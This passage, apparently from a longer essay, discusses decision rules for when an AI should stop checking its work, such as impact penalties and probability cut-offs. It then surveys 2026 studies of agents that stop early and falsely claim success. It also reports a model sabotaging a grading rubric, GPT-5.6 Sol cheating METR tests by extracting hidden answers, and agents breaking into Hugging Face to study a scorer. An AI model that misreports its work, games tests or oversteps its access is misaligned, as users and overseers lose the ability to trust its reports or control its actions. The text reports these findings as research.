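An impact penalty puts the factories back into the calculation without naming them. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI the utility function

U = u − μR

where u is the value of the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They require u to have an upper limit, so that the AI can't make up for a huge impact with a huge success. The goal of a good tray already has one.

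R is hard to define because every action changes the position of some atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the AI's predictions for a world in which it was turned on with those for a world in which the signal to turn it on got lost. In one version, they describe each world by billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest difference between the two predictions in the probability of any combination of values. An AI that took over a planet would almost certainly disturb some of these variables.

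In the earlier inequality, μ times the amount a round adds to R acts as an extra penalty on that round. If this penalty is the same every round, it eventually ends the checking, as any other fixed penalty would. But a recount that affects little else may add nothing to R. In the version that uses the largest difference, a recount adds to R only if it increases that difference, and making the paperclips has probably had a bigger effect already. The AI would then leave the factories alone and recount the tray for ever.

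Alexander Turner's attainable utility preservation, which *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced, measures impact by what the agent becomes able to do. The designer lists some auxiliary goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ is how well the agent could expect to do at it from now on if it began with a given action. The penalty is λ times

Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(doing nothing)

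Suppose the auxiliary goals are making staples and sweeping floors, and the AI could score 50 on each if it did nothing now. A round of checking wears its gripper slightly and lowers both scores to 49.9, an average relative change of 0.002. Seizing the factories raises them to 5,000 and 60, an average relative change of 49.6. With λ at 0.001, the penalties are 2 × 10⁻⁶ for a round of checking and about 0.05 for seizing the factories. The AI runs four rounds, which reduce its doubt to one in a million, and then stops because a fifth would gain only 9 × 10⁻⁷, less than its penalty. It never seizes the factories, because doing so could gain at most 0.01, which is also less than the penalty.

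This result depends on the wear on the gripper. The formula compares a minute of checking with a minute of idling, so it does not penalise the time itself. If checking left the AI's abilities exactly as idling would, the AI would never stop checking.

#### Doubt about impact

An AI that can't be certain about its tray can't be certain that its impact is low either. Whether this uncertainty makes it start checking again depends on what the penalty applies to. In Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, R is a number that the AI calculates by comparing its own predictions, so it doesn't need to check its actual impact, just as a program with a halting line doesn't need to check whether its credence is accurate.

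However, the penalty only covers effects that the AI predicts. If it doesn't foresee that its waste will poison a river, the penalty doesn't include the poisoning. An AI might even score better by not finding out about such effects. Armstrong and Levinstein also worry that an AI could alter the part of itself that makes the predictions, which would change R.

If the penalty applies to actual damage, the AI has a reason to check for damage as well as checking the tray. Suppose it has reduced the probability of a bad tray to one in a million, but gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to having damaged the building's wiring, which is penalised as heavily as a bad tray. Inspecting the wiring could then be worth a thousand times more than recounting the clips. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that news that an AI had done something could affect economic policy. An AI penalised for that effect would have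 a reason to keep the news from spreading, and doing so could be far worse than the effect itself.

#### Setting the weight

One way to choose μ is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein don't think this is especially safe. The AI might go from doing nothing to doing something dangerous in a single step, and some tasks may have no safe setting.

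The tray is an easier case. Of the three plans from the discussion of satisficers, stopping succeeds with probability 0.995, one more check with 0.9995, and seizing the factories with 0.9999999. If their impacts are 0, one in a million and 1, any μ between about 0.0005 and 4,500 makes the AI check once more and leave the factories alone. The range is so wide because seizing the factories adds so little to the chance of success. The designer can't count on such a wide range with a goal such as curing cancer, where success itself changes the world.

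Researchers have mostly tested these penalties in small or artificial settings. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that attainable utility preservation produced cautious but effective behaviour in a range of gridworlds (simple simulated environments made of squares). It worked even when the auxiliary goals were random, which is encouraging because the designer doesn't need to know in advance which side effects matter.

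Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three weaknesses of the original method: the agent has to work out the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, the designer has no principled way to choose λ, and there is no guarantee on how often harm occurs. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers, raise λ after each observed harm, and lower it after each safe action. In their tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the violation rate came close to their target. Their guarantee limits the average rate of harm over a long run, so it suits mistakes that people can observe and survive, but does not rule out a catastrophic first violation such as the seizure of the factories.

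### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest proposal is to treat any doubt below some cut-off as zero. In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon suggested a cut-off of 1 in 10,000. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying within the next day, although the mortality tables of the time put that risk at about 1 in 10,000. More recently, Nicholas Smith's *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* and Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* have defended the idea that people may ignore very improbable outcomes.

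Monton argues that people should discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever the stakes. In the case known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for some money and promises an enormous reward in return. If the promised reward is large enough, paying has higher expected utility than refusing, however unlikely the stranger is to be honest. Monton objects that people who maximise expected utility will, with high probability, end up poor for no good reason.

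The paperclip AI faces no such payoff, but a probability cut-off still works on it. If the cut-off is Buffon's figure of 1 in 10,000, two rounds of checking bring the AI's doubt down from 1 in 100 to the cut-off, and it expects no gain from a third.

The designer has to ensure that the AI ignores the doubt only when choosing what to do, and keeps its actual credence in memory so that later evidence can still correct it. The AI also needs a default of stopping, for the same reason that an AI certain of its tray needs one. The default should apply to every choice after the cut-off, because an AI that ignores small probabilities will also ignore a 1 in 20,000 chance that some pointless activity burns down the workshop.

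#### Stakes

A fixed cut-off doesn't depend on what is at stake. Suppose an AI inspects a dam whose failure would kill 10,000 people. If it stops checking when it puts the probability of failure at 1 in 10,000, the expected number of deaths is 1, and another check with no drawbacks would have reduced it to 0.1. An AI with a small penalty per check would check a dam for longer than a tray of paperclips, but an AI with a fixed cut-off stops at the same level of doubt for both.

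Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to avoid this insensitivity altogether. They call a theory reckless if, for any sure payoff and any positive probability, some finite payoff is large enough to make the gamble better. Under a theory that is reckless about years of happy life, someone should give up 100 certain years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a long enough life. A theory that avoids recklessness has to be timid: at some point it rules out accepting a very slightly lower chance of a larger payoff, however much larger that payoff is. The only other option is to deny that "better than" is transitive. A designer who adopts a cut-off is choosing timidity, which seems harmless for paperclips, where there is no larger payoff, but quite wrong for the dam unless the cut-off is far lower.

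#### Dividing up the possibilities

After one "pass" from the original camera, the AI still gives a 1 in 892 chance that the tray is bad, which is above Buffon's cut-off. But suppose a bad tray has exactly one bad clip, equally likely to be any of the 32. Then each clip has a 1 in 28,544 chance of being bad, which is below the cut-off. So of two AIs with the same evidence and the same goal, one that lists the possible faults clip by clip ignores them all and stops, while one that considers only whether the tray is bad checks again.

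Barrington (2022) adds in *Deontological decision theory* that excluding a possibility distorts every other choice that depends on it. For example, if the AI excludes the possibility that clip 7 is bad, it would not pay a cent for a ticket that pays $1 million if the clip is bad, although the ticket is worth about $35.

For a yes-or-no goal, the designer can solve the problem simply by applying the cut-off to the total probability of failure. For goals that can fail to different degrees, the designer also has to decide which failures to add together.

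#### Small risks that add up

Now suppose the AI carries out 10,000 independent tasks and drops each one at a doubt of 10⁻⁴. The chance that at least one has failed is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

How much this matters depends on how the tasks are related. If they are orders for 10,000 different customers, on average about one customer gets a bad tray, which most businesses would accept. If they are welds in one pipeline, the pipeline probably leaks, because the doubts the AI ignored about each weld together make failure more likely than success.

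The designer can instead apply the cut-off to the whole pipeline. To reduce the doubt about the pipeline to 10⁻⁴, the AI has to reduce the doubt about each weld to about 10⁻⁸. This takes six rounds per weld instead of two, a modest increase in work. But the calculation assumes that the rounds keep finding faults at the same rate, which doesn't hold if the instrument may be stuck.

The level at which an agent applies its cut-off can also make it exploitable. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) examines "money pumps" against people who ignore small probabilities. A money pump is a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. A simple one works on an AI that ignores probabilities below 10⁻⁴. The AI assigns a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to a tray being bad, and a coin toss will decide whether the tray ships. The AI holds insurance against the $1,000 fine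 for shipping a bad tray.

Before the toss, the chance of a fine is 0.75 × 10⁻⁴, so the AI ignores it. A trader offers to swap the AI's insurance for one cent, payable only if the tray ships, and charges a tenth of a cent for the swap. The AI accepts. If the tray ships, the chance of a fine doubles to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the AI pays 10 cents to get the insurance back. It loses 9.1 cents if the tray ships and a tenth of a cent if it doesn't. An AI that looked ahead would refuse the first trade, so this version works only against a short-sighted one.

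Kosonen has also used discounting in population ethics. Many philosophers want to deny the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that enough mediocre lives are better than any number of great ones. But given some plausible assumptions, it seems to follow from the milder claim that, for one person, a guaranteed mediocre life is better than a small enough chance of a great one. According to Barrington, Kosonen argues that someone who discounts small probabilities can accept the milder claim and still deny the Repugnant Conclusion. Barrington replies that combining discounting with the view that great lives are superior leads to a conclusion he calls preposterous.

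Others have questioned whether risk is a matter of probability at all. On the normic theory, roughly, the risk of an event depends on how abnormal it would be, meaning how much explanation it would call for. If every weld's failure would be equally abnormal, then the failure of at least one weld would be just as abnormal as the failure of any particular one, so the risk doesn't grow with the number of welds. Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson objected in 2024 that risks do add up. In *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk* (2026), Martin Smith replies that reinterpreting the theory can avoid this criticism to an extent. An engineer whose pipeline has a 63% chance of leaking needs to know that, whichever account of "risk" is right.

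### Stopping and reliability

Applied to the same tray, with the same starting doubt of 1 in 100, the designs give these results.

| Design | Rounds before stopping | Average doubt about a tray | Expected bad trays in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 0.05 on average | 1 in 105 | 95 |
| Quantilizer choosing whole plans, q = 0.01 | 1.3 on average | 1 in 1,300 | 8 |
| Quantilizer choosing one round at a time, q = 0.01 | It never stops | Falls towards 0 | None delivered |
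| Impact penalty of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per round | 4 | 1 in a million | 0.01 |
| Impact penalty that a round doesn't trigger | It never stops | Falls towards 0 | None delivered |
| Cut-off of 10⁻⁴, with stopping as the default | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

The designer can make any of these more reliable by changing its setting, but the drawbacks differ. Dividing the cut-off or the penalty by ten adds one round and makes the tray ten times more reliable. Lowering q to 0.001 reduces the quantilizer's doubt to about 1 in 11,000, but raises the chance that it seizes the factories from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Even with q at 0.01, a quantilizer that fills 10,000 separate orders has about a 63% chance of seizing them at least once, compared with 1% for the workers.

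For a task like this one, a cut-off with a default of stopping seems the best way to end the checking, but it doesn't restrain what the AI does to reach the cut-off. If its camera may be stuck, an AI with a cut-off of 1 in 100,000 would need a better instrument. It would also need an impact penalty, or some other penalty, to keep it from seizing a factory to build that instrument.

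## How current AI agents decide that a task is done

Current AI agents don't use any of these rules to decide when to stop. Most are large language models (programs that produce text) connected to tools that let them run commands, edit files or search the web. *MCAIR* (2026) describes the basic loop, in which the model receives a context at each step and produces some reasoning and an action. The context normally includes the user's instruction and a record of what has happened so far.

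A run usually ends when the model gives a final answer instead of taking another action. The software around the model can also end the run when the agent reaches a limit on steps, time or money, or when an outside test passes. A paperclip agent might stop because it wrote "I have made 32 paperclips", because it had used its 50 steps, or because a camera check returned "pass". The step limit ends the run whether or not the tray of paperclips is good.

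### What carries over from the paperclip argument

A language model calculates the probability of what text comes next. A model that gives the words "the task is complete" a probability of 0.9 is 90% likely to write them, which is different from having a credence of 0.9 that the tray is good. Nothing in the loop compares the expected utility of stopping with that of checking again, so Bostrom's prediction doesn't follow for these agents. Training might still produce a model that behaves as if it made the comparison.

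The result about finite evidence still matters because the agent learns about its work only through its tools, which can indicate success when the work is wrong. A user who reads the final answer also depends on the agent's own report, which can be wrong too.

The problem with goals defined on readings also applies to current agents. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score from a grader. If the score depends only on the agent's final report, a convincing false report of success can score as well as a true one.

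### Stopping early and claiming success

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied systems in which several language-model agents share a task. Six human experts helped them identify 14 types of failure, and the latest version of the paper covers 1,642 recorded runs. Not recognising when to stop accounts for 12.4% of the failures, about twice the 6.2% given for premature termination in Meiklejohn's (2026) summary, *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*. Missing or incomplete verification is a separate category.

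Newer studies have looked more closely at what agents claim when they stop. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as checking a billing service for security problems or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Most models ran in their developers' command-line tools. The files in each job fit in every model's context, and a file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file.

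| What the agent did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed at least one file and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed at least one file and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed at least one file and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those runs ended in a misleading report. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these defects, while agents that covered every file missed 32.4%.

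This problem differs from the paperclip AI's doubt about its tray. The reviewing agents had a record of which files they had opened, and it contradicted their reports, so they didn't need another check to find out that the review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues made the jobs large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the 67.9% figure is not an estimate for ordinary work. In a separate experiment, they required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to other agents. More runs then covered every file, but between 83% and 100% of each model's incomplete reviews were still misleading.

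One suggested explanation is that training rewards agents for appearing to finish a task. A more tedious task takes more effort to do, but claiming to have done it still takes little. The earlier inequality for when another round is worthwhile leads to the same conclusion. If the grader can't tell a complete review from an incomplete one, opening another file takes effort without increasing the reward, so even an agent that maximised that reward perfectly would stop early. The same reasoning keeps the paperclip AI checking for ever because it has a different goal.

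Smyth and colleagues didn't test whether training causes the false claims. They note that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, made similar claims, which OpenAI blamed on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for honestly admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

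Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared what agents claimed with the state of the databases they were supposed to change. In simulated customer service, agents failed 1,730 of 9,876 tasks. They falsely claimed success in 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result. The customer's ability to check may explain the difference, but Advani cautions that telecom was the only domain that allowed it and had just 15 false claims.

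These rates limit how much evidence an agent's claim of success provides. Even if the agents reported every real success, a claim of success would have a likelihood ratio of at most about 2.2 on the airline tasks and about 30 on the telecom tasks, compared with 99 for a "pass" from the paperclip camera.

Advani also examined older results from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, produced with models from around 2024. In failed runs where the agent explicitly reported an outcome, it reported success 75.8% of the time. This figure covers only two of the four agent designs. Advani excluded the other two because they reported success every time they finished, so their reports gave no information about whether they had succeeded.

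More reasoning didn't prevent false claims. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it acts, made false claims in 79% of its failures, the highest rate in the customer-service tasks. It tended to reason that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

### Carrying on after the task is done

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in simulated houses. The agents see only what is in front of them and get no signal that an action has worked. An agent that has to turn on a lamp must also end the run by reporting success. Chen and colleagues score the state of the lamp separately from the report, so they can measure both how often agents report success when the task isn't done and how often they fail to report it when the task is done.

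Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each reached the goal in about 40% of the 1,000 episodes. Doubao also reported this correctly in 37.1% of all episodes, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL reached the goal, it kept going until it ran out of steps.

Most of InternVL's actions after reaching the goal were movements around the house. Chen and colleagues describe this behaviour as drift, though it resembles over-verification because the agent is in doubt and doesn't stop. Some of the movements may have been attempts to get a better look, but we can't tell from the experiment. When models reported correctly, they did so on average within two steps of reaching the goal, so there is little sign of long checking before a correct report.

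Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, ended 69.9% of its episodes with a false report. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, the agent had made no progress towards the goal in between 65% and 88% of false claims of success.

Chen and colleagues then told the agents when something blocked their path or an object was too far away to use. With this feedback, Claude Sonnet 4 became less quick to report success without getting much better at recognising when it had finished. Its false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but it ran out of steps 8.5 points more often, and its rate of correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points.

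An agent can also keep working when it has no doubt. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a "termination miss" as a run in which the agent keeps reasoning or using tools after giving its final answer. Reasoning models can keep reasoning after finding the right answer, which researchers call overthinking.

Repetition alone isn't evidence of either problem. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that one model, Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Some repetition may just be part of exploring a task.

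The results that look most like Bostrom's example come from tests of bounded goals. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models tasks such as keeping a quantity near a target, where too much is also bad. After a period of success, the models sometimes began increasing a single quantity without limit. Doubt about the target doesn't seem to explain this, because the models could see the current state and received a reward at every step. This behavior is a reason to worry about whether models respect limits on their goals, but the models were overshooting the target rather than checking whether they had met it.

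None of these studies shows a deployed agent acquiring resources merely to re-check finished work, but they were unlikely to reveal such behavior. Smyth and colleagues kept their agents in isolated containers with restricted internet access, and the agents in the simulated houses could acquire only household objects. The lack of a reported case is therefore only weak evidence that agents wouldn't do this if they could.

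### When the outside check is wrong

A designer can let an outside check, often another language model known as a judge, decide when the agent has finished. Advani tried five judges with several sets of instructions and measured how often each rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success.

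When allowed to flag 10% of runs for human review, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its alarms were false, so it is more useful for choosing which runs a person should inspect than for deciding when an agent should stop.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an early prototype in which one language model rewrote another's instructions for grading code, to bring the grades closer to those of human experts. At one point, the rewriting model replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The paper recommends that a rejection by a mechanical check always override a model's approval. This is sensible if the checks are sound, but two audits by OpenAI show that they often aren't.

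SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the existing code, and writes a fix without seeing the tests that grade it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. The rate among the other 362 may well be lower, because the auditors picked problems that models often failed.

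Most of these flaws cause the tests to reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require particular details of the solution. One test requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a working fix with a different function name fails. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests check for features that the description leaves out.

An agent that keeps working until it passes a test like this may never stop, even after it has finished the task. It would go on changing a correct program until it ran out of budget or happened to guess the missing name. This can't happen on SWE-bench, where the model never sees the tests, but it could happen to any agent whose owner tells it to continue until everything passes. The paperclip AI was in a similar position when its owner demanded a credence of 0.99999 and its camera might be stuck.

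A "fail" from these tests is therefore weak evidence that the work is wrong. Other flaws weaken a "pass" as evidence. OpenAI found that, for some tasks, all the leading models it examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text, which means these were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A model that has memorized the official fix may well have repaired the program, so its pass is still evidence that the task is done, but it is much poorer evidence that the model could repair a program that was not in its training data.

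OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An agent-assisted review counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. Correct work again fails when tests are too strict or requirements are missing, and work that follows the instructions can fail when the prompt is misleading. But some tests cover too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The agent-assisted review found this to be the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%.

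Models have passed some of the broken tasks. The highest pass rate OpenAI reports is 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of those passes were on broken tasks. Tests that cover too little could account for about 30 of them. In the other 26 or more, the model met requirements that the prompt had left out or got wrong. It may have guessed well or had another source. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

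### Passing a test without doing the task

An agent can pass even a well-written test without completing the task if it finds a way round the test. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests.

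| How METR counts attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. Every row uses the same runs, so the more than twentyfold gap between the lowest and highest estimates comes entirely from how METR treats the cheating.

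The highest figure describes how well the model passes the scorer's checks. The lowest is closer to how well it does the tasks, but it would be too high if METR missed some of the cheating, and too low if the model cheated on some tasks it could have solved honestly. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

An agent that has the expected answer can pass a test even if it can't do the work, and rerunning the same test won't reveal this. Agents may also put effort into studying the scorer. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked.
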